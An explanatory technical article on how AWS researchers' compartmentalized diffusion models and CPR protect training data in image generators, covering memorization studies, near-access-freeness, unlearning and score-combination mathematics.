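# Stefano Soatto and colleagues on protecting training data in image generators: compartmentalized diffusion models and CPR

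## What the methods protect, and the ideas they rest on

An image generator is a neural network trained on a very large collection of existing pictures to produce new ones, usually from a written prompt. The owners of the existing pictures still have concerns after training. An illustrator may let a developer use a portfolio and later withdraw it. A photo agency may want credit or a fee when its pictures influence an output. A photographer may find that an ordinary prompt produces a near-copy of one of her pictures.

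Aditya Golatkar, Alessandro Achille, Stefano Soatto and colleagues at AWS AI Labs, a research group within Amazon, proposed two methods for these situations. Compartmentalized diffusion models (CDM) train a separate component, either a full model or a small set of added parameters, on each data source, so that the developer can later delete or credit that source. *Training Data Protection with Compositional Diffusion Models* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2023), a preprint posted in August 2023 and last revised in October 2024, describes CDM. CPR, short for copy-protected generation with retrieval, keeps private images out of training. It retrieves a few of them when a user requests a picture and bounds how much of them the output can reveal. The team presented the method in *CPR* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2024) at CVPR 2024, a large computer-vision conference.

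The owners' requests are hard to meet with an ordinary generator. Each training image slightly adjusts the same set of weights, the numbers that determine what the network does. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, has 890 million weights and was trained on 160 million images, so no weight belongs to any one image. Golatkar and colleagues describe the information from different images as "mixed irreversibly". Deleting an image from the training data does not change a network that has already been trained.

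### Diffusion models and the score

CDM and CPR both apply to diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. During training, the developer takes a clean image, picks a noise level at random and adds that much noise. In the notation of Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, the noisy image is

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

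Here x_0 is the clean image, ε is random Gaussian noise, and a_t falls from 1 (a clean picture) to 0 (pure noise). The network receives x_t and the noise level t and predicts the noise the developer added. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted noise and the actual noise. To generate a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and applies the network many times, removing a little noise at each step. A text prompt enters as an extra input, encoded as a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

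Both methods depend on a second way of describing the same network. Every possible image can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per pixel value, and the logarithm of its probability as the height of a landscape at that point. Each noise level has its own probability distribution, p_t, and so its own landscape. The gradient of this landscape, ∇ log p_t(x_t), is called the score, and it points in the direction in which changing the noisy image x_t raises its probability fastest. A network that predicts noise also estimates the score, because the estimated score is the predicted noise with its sign reversed, divided by √(1 − a_t). Scores are lists of numbers of equal length, so a sampler can compute a weighted sum of two models' scores for the same noisy image at every step. CDM merges its components this way, and CPR uses the same method to bring in retrieved images.

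The score also explains why copying is always a risk. Because a training set is finite, a network that fitted its training objective perfectly would learn a landscape with one peak per training image. As the noise fell, the score would lead every starting point to one of those peaks, so the generator would return only training images. Real generators make new pictures because they don't fit the objective perfectly, but they can fit some images more closely than others.

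### How often generators copy

In January 2023, Nasr and colleagues published the best-known early count of copied training images. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. They flagged a caption when at least ten of its 500 outputs were nearly identical to one another, then compared the flagged outputs with the training images. They counted 94 copies by a strict pixel-distance rule, and 109 after adding near-copies they found by eye. The yield was tiny, even though the search favoured duplicated images. The same procedure on Imagen, a larger Google model, found 23 copies from only 1,000 prompts. Photographs with a recognizable person as the main subject made up 58% of the images extracted from Stable Diffusion.

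Developers responded in part by removing duplicates from their training data, and *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) notes that verbatim copying became much rarer in newer models. Other forms of copying survived, including what Webster (2023) called "template verbatims" in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*. These are outputs that keep a training image largely intact while some part of it varies, and Webster found them even in systems whose developers had removed duplicates. Online shops are a natural source of them, because a print-on-demand site pastes thousands of designs onto the same photograph of a person in a T-shirt, and a duplicate filter may treat the results as different images.

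Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, tested how easily an ordinary user could trigger this. They combined 108 product phrases, such as "unisex t-shirts", with simple descriptions like "floral" or "blue", and ran them through Stable Diffusion 1.4. Forty-three of the phrases reproduced at least one template, and the researchers identified 67 templates in total. One prompt for a blue T-shirt returned the face of a real person whom the prompt did not mention. Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux-Schnell and Midjourney 6.1 also reproduced templates, though to a lesser extent. The researchers tested these newer models only with phrases that had already worked on version 1.4, so the results show that copying persists but not how often it occurs.

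All of these counts depend on a judgment about how similar an output must be to a training image to be called a copy. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, attached an error rate to that judgment. For each of 61 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 was known to have memorized, they compared the model's outputs with its outputs for 300 control captions whose images it had not memorized. At a false-discovery rate of 5%, meaning that on average at most one in twenty of the selected images should be a mistake, they certified 36 of the 61 as typically reproduced. A version of the test that uses the closest output, and so detects occasional copying, certified about 46. Neither figure shows how common memorization is across the training data, because the 61 images were chosen for being memorized.

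Their other experiment is more relevant to CDM. They trained small diffusion models from scratch on subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel images, and drew 500 samples from each model. The model trained on 100 images produced 483 copies, the model trained on 200 produced 401, and the model trained on 500 produced 103. At 1,000 images the count dropped to 2 in one run and 6 in another, but training three times longer raised it to 24. CDM trains a separate component on each source, so each component gets fewer images, and copying was worst with small training sets. CDM components can start from a large pretrained model, so these numbers do not apply directly, but the results are still a reason to doubt that separating the data prevents copying by itself.

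### Four kinds of protection

The CDM paper distinguishes four protections that are easy to run together. Suppose a training set contains 300 drawings by one illustrator.

- **Differential privacy** limits the influence of each drawing in advance. The developer adds noise during training so that the finished model would have been almost equally likely to result without that drawing.
- **Removal**, also called unlearning, comes afterwards. The illustrator withdraws the drawings, and the developer must turn the system into what it would have been without them.
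- **Copy protection** concerns outputs. The drawings may stay in the training data, but the generator must not produce pictures substantially similar to them.
- **Attribution** estimates how much the drawings contributed to a particular generated image. It takes nothing out of the model.

A method can provide one of these without providing the others. A network whose weights stored the whole training set would completely violate differential privacy, but it could still satisfy a copy-protection rule if it never generated anything close to a protected work. Similarly, after the 300 drawings are removed, the generator may still produce something like them, because other artists drew similar subjects or because the prompt closely describes one of the drawings. Golatkar and colleagues claim that CDM provides removal, attribution and copy protection, and they leave training its components with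 differential privacy to future work.

### Near access-freeness

The AWS group took its definition of copy protection from Vyas, Kakade and Barak's *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023). The definition follows the structure of US copyright law, under which a plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Similarity by chance is not infringement, so two poets who independently write the same poem each hold a valid copyright.

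Vyas and colleagues therefore compare the generator with a safe model, one assumed to have had no access to the protected work C. The safe model could be a copy of the generator trained on everything except C; in CPR it can be the base model, which never saw the private images. A generator p is k-near access-free (k-NAF) if, for every protected work C and every prompt x,

Δ( p(·|x) ‖ safe_C(·|x) ) ≤ k

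Δ is a divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and k is the largest divergence allowed. If the logarithms are base 2, k is measured in bits. A smaller k keeps the generator closer to the safe model.

The strictest choice of Δ is the maximum divergence, which takes the output y with the largest ratio p(y|x) / safe_C(y|x) and returns the logarithm of that ratio. If this is at most k, then no output is more than 2^k times as likely under the generator as under the safe model. Adding up the probabilities of all outputs that would count as copies of C gives

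P_model(copy) ≤ 2^k × P_safe(copy)

If the safe model would produce a copy by accident once in a billion attempts, then with k = 10 the factor is 1,024, and the generator copies at most about once in a million attempts. With k = 30 the factor exceeds a billion, so the bound on the probability of copying is above 1 and guarantees nothing. A value of k therefore means little unless one also knows how likely the safe model is to produce the copy, and whoever applies the definition must decide what value is acceptable.

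Vyas and colleagues also allow the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio over the generator's outputs, whereas the maximum divergence takes the worst case. Because it is an average, the KL divergence can stay small even if the generator occasionally emits a copy. For example, a generator might behave like the safe model 99% of the time and emit a copy of C the other 1%, while the safe model would emit one once in a billion outputs. The copy is then ten million times likelier than under the safe model, but the KL divergence is only about 0.22 bits. To get a similar inequality with the KL divergence, Vyas and colleagues have to assume that the logarithm of the ratio stays near its average for almost all outputs, and even then the bound gains an extra term for the exceptions. CPR-KL, one of the two algorithms in the CPR paper, uses this divergence.

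Measuring distributions can capture similarities that a pixel-by-pixel comparison of pictures would miss. In the blog post *Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Barak gives the example of Andy Warhol's reworkings of a photograph of the musician Prince. They differ from the photograph in a great many pixels, yet a few bits of information are enough to describe the change. Unlike a pixel count, a budget in bits applies whatever transformation separates the output from the original. Later critics have disputed whether it also matches what a court would call copying.

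### Model disgorgement

Soatto, Achille, Michael Kearns and Carson Klingenberg surveyed the wider range of removal methods shortly before the CDM preprint. *AI Model Disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2023) uses "disgorgement", a legal term for giving up wrongful gains, to mean eliminating the effects of improperly used data from a trained model. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a revised version (2024), which sorts the methods into five families.

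| Method | What the developer does | When | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Discards the model and trains again without the data | After a request | Deterministic |
| Selective forgetting | Estimates the data's effect on the weights and cancels it, often adding noise | After a request | Probabilistic |
| Compartmentalization | Trains components on separate parts of the data, then deletes or retrains those affected | Planned before training | Deterministic |
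| Differential privacy | Adds noise so that no single item has much influence | During training | Probabilistic |
| Dataset emulation | Trains on synthetic data made to differ from the originals | Before training the final model | Deterministic |

Retraining gives the cleanest result, but it is too expensive if requests keep arriving, and the new model may behave differently enough to break products built on the old one. Selective forgetting is exact for simple statistical models, but the estimate is unreliable for deep networks, so the developer has to test how much information remains.

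Differential privacy gives weaker protection to owners with many works. Achille and colleagues describe its strength by how well a test can detect whether an item was in the training data. A test with false-alarm probability α succeeds with probability at most e^ε × α, plus a small allowance, where ε is the privacy parameter. For ε = 1 and a 5% false-alarm rate, that is about 14%, little better than guessing. But ε grows with the number of items, and for three images the bound already exceeds 100%, so a guarantee set per image is of no use to the illustrator with 300 drawings. Grouping each owner's works during training can fix this if the developer knows the groups beforehand.

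Dataset emulation was furthest from practical use as a source of training data. In the survey's trial, a flower classifier reached 52% accuracy when trained on emulated images, compared with 96% when trained on the originals.

CDM is a compartmentalization method. In earlier image-classification experiments that the survey reproduces, such methods cut the computation needed for a removal request to as little as 0.3% of full retraining, but they made more classification errors. The results depend largely on how the developer divides the data. If the withdrawn images are spread over every part, the developer must retrain every component. If one owner's images fill one part, the developer can delete that component at once, but a component trained on a narrow collection tends to be biased towards it, and combining several such components may degrade the whole system. CDM has to overcome this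 problem in particular because it is meant for data that arrive owner by owner.

When Soatto was interviewed for the news outlet Semafor in May 2024, AWS had not yet applied these methods to any commercial model, and he called it "still early days" (Quach, 2024, *'Disgorgement'*). In their survey, Achille and colleagues write that disgorgement is "not intended as a substitute" for careful collection, documentation and licensing of data, but an additional option for when a cohort of data has to be removed. Compartmentalization depends on that documentation, because a developer who did not record whose images were whose before training cannot give each owner a separate component that can be deleted.

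## Training one component per source, then removing or crediting a source

CDM trains each component on one source, but a single owner rarely has enough images to teach a network what pictures look like in general. Golatkar and colleagues therefore start every component from the same backbone, a network pretrained on a "safe training set" of data that the developer does not expect to have to remove.

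The AWS team tried both full models and adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, as components. For generation from text prompts, they fine-tuned all the weights of Stable Diffusion 2.1 for about 15,000 steps. For generation from a class the user picks, such as a bird species, they froze a backbone trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and learned eight extra input vectors per class. An owner can train an adapter locally and send it to the developer without sharing the images.

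### Combining the scores

Let λ_i be source i's share of the training images and p_i the distribution of its images. Adding noise affects an image in the same way whatever its source, so at every noise level the whole collection is a mixture of the noisy sources in the original shares:

p(x_t) = λ_1 p_1(x_t) + … + λ_n p_n(x_t)

The sampler needs the score of this mixture, ∇ log p(x_t). The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so ∇p_i can be rewritten as p_i ∇ log p_i. This gives

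∇ log p(x_t) = Σ_i λ_i ∇p_i(x_t) / p(x_t) = Σ_i w_i(x_t) ∇ log p_i(x_t)

where w_i(x_t) = λ_i p_i(x_t) / p(x_t)

Each ∇ log p_i on the right is the score that component i estimates. By Bayes' rule, its weight w_i is the probability that the noisy image x_t came from source i. If every component estimated its score exactly, the weighted sum would equal the score of a perfect jointly trained model. Real networks make errors, so only experiments can show how close the combination comes to that model.

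To see how the weights behave, suppose each "image" is a single number. Each source supplies half the data, and its numbers are normally distributed with variance 1. The mean is −2 for the left source and 2 for the right. Noising multiplies a number by a signal factor γ (the √a_t of the earlier noising formula) and adds enough noise to keep each source's variance at 1. The right source's weight is the probability that a noisy value x came from that source, which is 1/(1 + exp(−4γx)). At x = 1, this weight is about 0.55 when γ is 0.05, near the start of generation, and 0.98 when γ reaches 1 and no noise is left.

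Equal averaging doesn't account for this change. In the example, the right component's score is 2γ − x and the left component's is −2γ − x, so their average is −x at every noise level. That is the score of a single normal distribution centred on 0, so the sampler would mostly produce numbers midway between the sources, where neither has much data. Golatkar and colleagues saw the same effect in images when they combined a component trained on birds with one trained on cars. Equal averaging produced distorted images with parts of both, while the mixture weights produced recognizable images of birds or cars.

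The developer could compute the weights from the diffusion models, but Golatkar and colleagues considered this too slow and estimated them with a classifier. To train it, they pick a source and one of its images, add a random amount of noise, and have a small network predict the source. With enough training, its output probabilities approach the weights. The paper's version of Bayes' rule leaves out λ_i, and its training recipe appears to pick all sources equally often. This works if the sources are the same size. Otherwise, the developer has to pick them in proportion to their shares or correct the classifier's output afterwards.

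For Stable Diffusion, they skipped the training and compared images directly. They summarized each source by a few typical embeddings from CLIP, a network that turns pictures into lists of numbers representing their content. At each step, the sampler predicts the finished image, embeds it, and converts the distance between that embedding and each source's embeddings into a weight for the source.

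### How much quality the separation costs

The main test used three collections of photographs: cats and dogs, birds, and cars. Golatkar and colleagues split each collection into two, four or eight parts by class label. They measured FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. They compared weighting the components by the classifier with two alternatives: averaging them equally and using one randomly chosen component at a time. The table gives averages over the three collections.

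| Components | Classifier | Equal averaging | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (jointly trained model) | 5.93 | – | – |
| 2 | 5.73 | 6.73 | 5.69 |
| 4 | 6.48 | 8.29 | 6.73 |
| 8 | 6.54 | 19.20 | 8.36 |

With eight components, using the classifier preserved most of the quality, but equal averaging did not. Golatkar and colleagues' abstract describes the eight-way result as "within 10%" of the jointly trained model. That is about right for the average, but the bird score worsened by 19%, from 3.73 to 4.43, and the car score by 12%. Random choice is meant to approximate equal averaging with less computation, yet with eight components it did much better than equal averaging. Golatkar and colleagues do not explain why.

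Two components did slightly better than one jointly trained model, by 0.2 FID points. The AWS team attributed this to a "regularization effect of ensembling", but later evidence makes that doubtful as a general rule. In *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) combined the scores of several diffusion models trained on the same data. This estimated the score a little better but did not consistently improve FID. Their models all saw the full dataset, unlike CDM's components, so the result does not rule out a benefit from splitting the data, though CDM's small improvement is weak evidence for one.

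A bigger problem is that the abstract reports a 14.33% improvement in the text-to-image experiment, but the score rose by only 3.3%. The experiment used MSCOCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, and measured TIFA, a 0 to 100 score for how well an image matches its prompt, based on automatic questions about the picture. The jointly trained model scored 81.1 and the best CDM combination scored 83.81. The 14.33% figure matches the drop in the shortfall from a perfect 100, from 18.9 to 16.19.

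The two systems also differed in training data, since the jointly trained model learned from all of MSCOCO, while each component learned from 1,000 images selected by aesthetic score. One component alone, trained on 1,000 of the more attractive images, scored 82.5. The jointly trained model scored below the original Stable Diffusion 2.1, at 81.7, so fine-tuning on the whole collection had slightly lowered the score. At least part of CDM's advantage therefore probably comes from the choice of images. To isolate the effect of separation, the team would have had to train one model on the same few thousand images. The method of weighting the components made no visible difference here either. With three components, equal averaging scored 83.72 and weighting by the classifier scored 83.57.

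### Removing a source

If an owner withdraws all her images, the developer only has to delete her component. If she withdraws only some, the developer retrains her component without them, starting from the last version saved before it was trained on any of them, and leaves the other components unchanged.

In their abstract, Golatkar and colleagues claim "(8x) faster forgetting" than with a jointly trained model. With eight equal shards, withdrawing one image means retraining on an eighth of the data. The advantage shrinks if the developer handles requests in batches. When k requests fall on images at random, they affect 8 × (1 − (7/8)^k) shards on average. Five requests affect 3.9 shards, ten affect 5.9 and twenty affect 7.4, so the saving drops from eightfold for one request to about twofold for five, 1.4-fold for ten and almost nothing for twenty. To limit this, Golatkar and colleagues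 recommend grouping images by owner or by how likely someone is to withdraw them. Using more shards also helps, but *SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning methods, notes that although each deletion then requires less retraining, the developer has more models to train and maintain.

The abstract also calls the forgetting "perfect". That is true of the components, because no other component was trained on the deleted one's data, but two other parts of the system can retain information. One is the backbone. If a withdrawn photograph was also in Stable Diffusion's pretraining data, deleting a component does not remove what the backbone learned from it. Removal is complete only if the backbone's training set contained none of the withdrawn data.

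The other is the classifier, because a network trained to tell all the sources apart has learned from the withdrawn images too. The developer can discard its output for the deleted source and rescale the rest to get the correct mixture weights for the remaining sources, but the classifier's own weights still depend on the withdrawn data. Golatkar and colleagues raise this objection against mixture-of-experts models, in which a learned router sends each input to a few specialized parts of the network. They write that a router trained on the complete data has to be retrained for every removal request. The same applies to CDM's trained classifier. The CLIP version avoids the problem because it stores separate embeddings for each source, which the developer can delete along with the component.

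Even with these gaps, separate components have a clear advantage over editing a single model. In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) tried to erase twelve artistic styles or objects, one after another, from a version of Stable Diffusion. Existing methods handled the first request well. After a few more, the model was losing unrelated abilities, and after twelve it no longer produced meaningful pictures. Each edit had moved the weights further from their original values. Starting again from the original weights and erasing every concept together preserved quality better, but required more computation with each request. Erasing concepts is a different task from removing particular images, but the damage comes from repeatedly editing shared weights, which CDM avoids.

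In *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2025) made a model of celebrity faces forget six particular portraits, one at a time. They tested this by partly noising each portrait, having the model restore it, and measuring how similar the result was to the original. Their method cut the similarity from 0.87 to 0.36 without harming FID. A cruder method, which trains the model to do badly on the portrait, cut it to 0.02 but ruined the images, raising FID from 30 to 334. Unlike CDM, methods like these work on a model that nobody prepared for removal. But the developer has to measure how much of the image is left, which CDM makes unnecessary for the removed component because each component is trained separately.

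### Crediting a source

CDM's attribution method divides up the probability of a finished image. At each step of generation, the score pushes neighbouring noisy images together or apart. The divergence, written div, measures this spreading, and adding it up along the path from noise to picture gives the change in log-probability. Because the combined score is a sum over components, the total separates into one term per component:

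L_i = ∫ div( [p_i(x_t) / p(x_t)] ∇ log p_i(x_t) ) dt

C_i = λ_i L_i / Σ_j λ_j L_j

C_i is the credit for source i, and the credits add up to 1.

Golatkar and colleagues tried this with one component trained on birds and another on cars. The mixture weights began close together but moved sharply towards one component within the first ten steps, and that component received most of the credit. When they instead used two components trained on separate parts of the bird collection, the weights stayed level for almost half of the generation before shifting towards one component, and the credit was more evenly divided.

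This shows that the formula behaves sensibly in an easy case, where anyone could tell which source deserves credit by looking at the picture. The paper has no test with a known right answer. The team did not delete a source and regenerate the images to see whether a high credit predicted a large change, or compare the credits with another attribution method. The bird-against-bird case is closer to what a photo agency would need. In that case the weights favour one source only late in generation, and the team did not explore why.

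Paying people by this formula would raise further problems. A source's credit can be negative or exceed 100%. In the two-source example above, at x = −1 with no noise left, the left source's share of the divergence is 127% and the right source's is −27%. The backbone receives no credit, although it may contribute much of the image's realism. The formula also credits only whole sources, and Golatkar and colleagues call attribution to a single training image extremely difficult.

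### Averaging the weights instead

If every component is a full model, CDM with n components needs n times the memory, and n times the computation at each step. Several members of the same team proposed a cheaper variant a year later. Biggs, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Soup*, also fine-tune one model per source from a shared backbone, but they average the models' weights into a single network:

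w_soup = k_1 w_1 + … + k_n w_n

The coefficients k_i add up to 1. The finished soup costs as much to store and run as one model. To remove source i, the developer subtracts its model and rescales:

w_soup ← (w_soup − k_i w_i) / (1 − k_i)

With nine equally weighted models, this means subtracting a ninth of the unwanted model's weights from the average and multiplying the result by 9/8. This gives exactly the average of the other eight, without any training. Biggs and colleagues also describe a "greedy" soup, which keeps a model only if it improves the score of the mixture so far. A withdrawn source could leave a trace in a greedy soup, because it may have influenced which other models the developer kept.

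Averaging weights works only if fine-tuning has changed them very little. A network's output then changes roughly in proportion to the change in its weights, so averaging the weights is close to averaging the scores. Diffusion Soup therefore approximates equal averaging of the scores, which also links it to copy protection. It cannot favour the bird model for one picture and the car model for the next without more computation.

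Biggs and colleagues fine-tuned nine versions of Stable Diffusion 2.1 on subjects such as animals, food and vehicles, with roughly a thousand images each. They scored the results with Image Reward, a model trained to predict which pictures people prefer. The equal-weight soup scored 0.45, compared with 0.34 for one model trained on all nine sets and 0.30 for the original Stable Diffusion. Removing any one subject from the soup left the score at 0.44 or higher.

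They present this as evidence of robust unlearning, and it shows that the remaining system still works. But they tested on general prompts, so the result does not show how well the soup generates vehicles once the vehicle model is removed. A drop of 0.01 also suggests that no single source added much to what the backbone and the other eight already supplied.

### Later systems built from separate components

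Researchers have since trained separate components at much larger scale, often for reasons unrelated to data protection. In *Decentralized Diffusion Models*, McAllister, Tancik and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a large generator on several groups of computers that do not communicate with each other. They extended CDM's derivation to flow matching, a broader family of methods that includes diffusion. On ImageNet, eight components reached an FID of 6.08, against 8.49 for a single model trained with the same amount of computation, so separation need not reduce quality. They sorted the images by visual similarity, which worked better than sorting at random, but this means one illustrator's drawings could end up in several components, and withdrawing them would affect all of those components. They also found that sixteen components did worse than eight, and they note that with one component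 per image the system could only reproduce its training data.

Their sampler worked best when it used only the component with the highest weight at each step. Villagra, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Data Alignment Governs Generation Quality in Decentralized Diffusion Models*, found a larger effect in *Paris* (2025), an openly released generator with eight isolated components. Using the two best-matched components gave an FID of 22.6, while combining all eight gave 47.9, even though the combination used the router's weights. They attribute this to components making poor predictions for images unlike their own training data, which violates the mixture formula's assumption that every component is accurate for every image.

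Both systems train their router on data from all the components, so the router, like CDM's classifier, has to be retrained when a component is removed. *The Superposition of Diffusion Models Using the Itô Density Estimator* (2024) introduces SuperDiff, which has no classifier to retrain. It calculates the mixture weights during generation from the probability each model assigns to the developing image. On CIFAR-10, two models trained on separate parts of the data and combined this way did better than one model trained on both parts.

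*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem differently, in a language model. Each data owner trains an expert and that expert's row of the router alongside a frozen public model, and deleting the expert also deletes its row. Removing the expert trained on news made news writing worse and barely changed results on other tasks. A version with four sources averaged 46.7 on benchmarks, compared with 51.5 for an unrestricted model trained on the same data with twice the computation. Optional joint tuning of the router raised the average to 47.8 but made the rows depend on one another again.

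Shi and colleagues also tested whether training data could be extracted from an expert. They prompted the models with the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents and counted a document as extracted if any of ten continuations nearly matched the original. The extraction rate was 0.1% for the public model (which was not trained on the mathematics data), 1.6% for the mathematics expert alone, and 0.7% for FlexOlmo with that expert. They recommend differential privacy for owners of sensitive data.

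Developers can easily lose this isolation when they have other priorities. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) built a language model from separate experts so that they could upgrade one skill at a time. It scored 49.1, while plain weight averaging of extensively trained models scored only 6.5, which suggests that Diffusion Soup's approach may not work as well for such models. But their method averages some layers across all the experts and trains the router on examples from every domain. Deleting one expert would leave traces of its data in those layers and the router until the developer averaged the layers again and retrained the router.

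## Generating from private images without copying them

CDM still trains on every owner's images, and it needs more components as the sources get smaller. Golatkar and colleagues note in the CDM paper that splitting the data into ever smaller shards leads, in the limit, to retrieval, where the developer stores images individually and looks up the relevant ones for each request. CPR uses this approach, combining a private store of images with a safe model trained on data the developer treats as public.

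### From a prompt to a mixed score

CPR finds relevant images with CLIP, which places pictures and text in one space, so a photograph of a lighthouse lies near the words "a lighthouse". For each request, the system takes four steps:

1. It converts the prompt into a CLIP embedding, c.
2. For each private image, it adds the distance from c to the caption's embedding and the distance from c to the image's embedding. It retrieves the m images with the smallest totals.
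3. It averages the embeddings of those m images into a single embedding, v.
4. At each denoising step, it computes one score with c as the prompt and another with v as the prompt, then combines them.

The AWS team used Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the safe model. They used Stable Diffusion unCLIP, a version that accepts image embeddings, for the image prompt v. Ideally the private score would come from a model fine-tuned on the retrieved images, but fine-tuning for every request would take far too long. Golatkar and colleagues prove that the error from using v instead is limited by how much fine-tuning would have changed the weights and by the distance between c and v. The bound contains unknown constants, so it doesn't give the size of the error in practice.

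The combination in step 4 is a weighted sum, which this section calls the mixed score:

s_mix = w_0 s(x_t, c) + w_1 s(x_t, v)

It has the same form as CDM's mixture formula, in which the weights change with the noisy image. The team instead kept w_0 and w_1 fixed because this was simpler and worked well. The user can lower w_1 to reduce the influence of the private images.

Without further protection, this kind of retrieval can leak details of particular pictures, because v carries them straight into the generator. Lebensold, Sanjabi and colleagues (2024), in *DP-RDM*, demonstrated this with a different retrieval-based generator. They filled a store with blank images and one illustration of the Eiffel Tower that had a Shutterstock watermark. The watermark appeared in the outputs even when the generator retrieved six images. They designed this as a worst case, but a real store could come close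 if it held only one picture relevant to a prompt.

### The geometric mean of two models

To limit copying, CPR uses a construction by Vyas and colleagues called CP-Δ. They split the training data so that each protected work is in only one half, train models q_1 and q_2 on the two halves, and sample from the normalized geometric mean:

p(y) = √(q_1(y) q_2(y)) / Z

Z is the sum of √(q_1(y) q_2(y)) over all outputs, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. An output needs support from both models to be likely under p. If each model has memorized a different picture that the other would never produce, p produces neither.

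In CPR, q_1 is the safe model and q_2 is the model with access to retrieved images. Suppose q_2 emits a copy of a private photograph half the time and otherwise behaves like the safe model, which would emit the copy once in a billion attempts. The geometric mean of the two emits it about once in 32,000 attempts, far less often than q_2 but still far more often than the safe model. CP-Δ has a stricter version, which takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each output and then normalizes. It would emit the copy about twice in a billion attempts.

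The NAF guarantee follows from adding the KL divergences of p from the two models. The ratio p / √(q_1 q_2) equals 1/Z for every output, so

KL(p ‖ q_1) + KL(p ‖ q_2) = 2 log(1/Z)

Neither divergence can exceed the sum, so p satisfies NAF with k = −2 log Z. Z is also 1 − H², where H is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how little two distributions overlap. H² is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The budget is therefore

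k = −2 log(1 − H²)

For example, let q_1 and q_2 be normal distributions with variance 1 and means −2 and 2. The square root of the product of their densities is e^(−2) times the density of N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. So p is N(0,1), Z is e^(−2), and the bound is 4 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The actual divergence of p from each model is 2 nats. The bound is twice that because it applies to the sum of the two divergences, which are equal here.

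Sampling midway between the two distributions is the intended result for copy protection, because it makes values typical of only one model unlikely. It was a defect in the CDM example, which used the same two distributions.

### Why averaging the scores is not enough

A diffusion model supplies scores, not the probabilities in the formula for p. The logarithm of p is half of log q_1 plus half of log q_2 minus a constant, so its gradient is the average of the two scores:

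∇ log p = ½ ∇ log q_1 + ½ ∇ log q_2

Averaging the two scores at every sampling step does not, in general, produce a sample from p. The standard sampler needs the score of the combined distribution after noising, whereas averaging the scores noises each distribution separately and then combines them. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) explains this problem for the closely related case of multiplying two models.

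This problem doesn't appear in the N(−2,1) and N(2,1) example, because both calculations give N(0,1) at every noise level. Suppose instead that both models have mean 0, with variance 1 for the safe model and 9 for the private model. Their geometric mean has variance 1.8. A standard sampler that adds fresh noise at each step and follows the exact average of the scores ends with a variance of about 2.47. The divergence of its output from the safe model is 0.28 nats, compared with 0.11 for the true geometric mean. That is still below the theorem's bound of 0.51 nats, but the theorem no longer guarantees this, because the sampler isn't drawing from p.

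CPR-KL deals with this by adding Langevin steps, as Du and colleagues had proposed. At each noise level, the sampler repeats the following update N times before moving on:

x ← x + (ε/4)(s_1 + s_2) + √ε z

Here s_1 and s_2 are the two models' scores, ε is a small step size and z is fresh random noise. With enough small steps, the samples converge to the distribution whose score the update follows, which is p at the last noise level. Du and colleagues tested this on two-dimensional products for which they could calculate the right answer. The average log-likelihood of the samples was −6.47 with the standard sampler and 1.79 with Langevin steps. Using the same computation for more denoising steps instead gave only −2.92. *MCMC-Correction of Score-Based Diffusion Models for Model Composition* (2023) repeats the experiment and also reports a large gap.

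The proof for CPR-KL relies on strong assumptions. In their supplement, Golatkar and colleagues assume that the log-densities are smooth and that the score estimates have limited errors and do not change abruptly. They also assume a log-Sobolev inequality, a condition under which Langevin sampling converges quickly. They let the step size and the score error shrink to zero as the number of steps grows without limit. Real images fit these conditions poorly. When little noise remains, pictures of birds and pictures of cars form separate clusters, and moving between them by small random steps can take impractically long. The team justifies the vanishing score error by citing the capacity of neural networks, but the private score comes from a network that never trained on the retrieved images. The paper doesn't state how many Langevin steps the experiments used.

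Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, offer a different correction. They generate a batch of images together and give each a weight that changes during sampling. For the geometric mean of two models, the log-weight falls at a rate of (σ_t²/8) ‖s_1 − s_2‖², where σ_t is the noise scale of the sampler. The sampler discards low-weight images and duplicates high-weight ones. In the example with variances 1 and 9, the two scores differ most far from 0, so the correction reduces the number of extreme values that made the distribution too wide. For copy protection, this would mean dropping images on which the private and safe models disagree strongly.

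The method takes a lot of computation for images. When Skreta and colleagues used it to strengthen the effect of prompts in Stable Diffusion XL, the uncorrected weights varied so much that the 64 images in each batch came out nearly identical, and they kept only one. They did not test whether the method prevents copying.

### Equal averaging in CDM

CDM's claim to copy protection is also based on the geometric mean. Golatkar and colleagues state in the CDM paper that equal averaging is equivalent to sampling from CP-Δ. But CDM has no Langevin steps, so its sampler does not in general draw from the geometric mean. If the equivalence held, the claim would extend approximately to Diffusion Soup, which imitates equal averaging. The guarantee also requires at least one component that has had no access to the protected work, and there is none if the work was in the shared backbone's training data.

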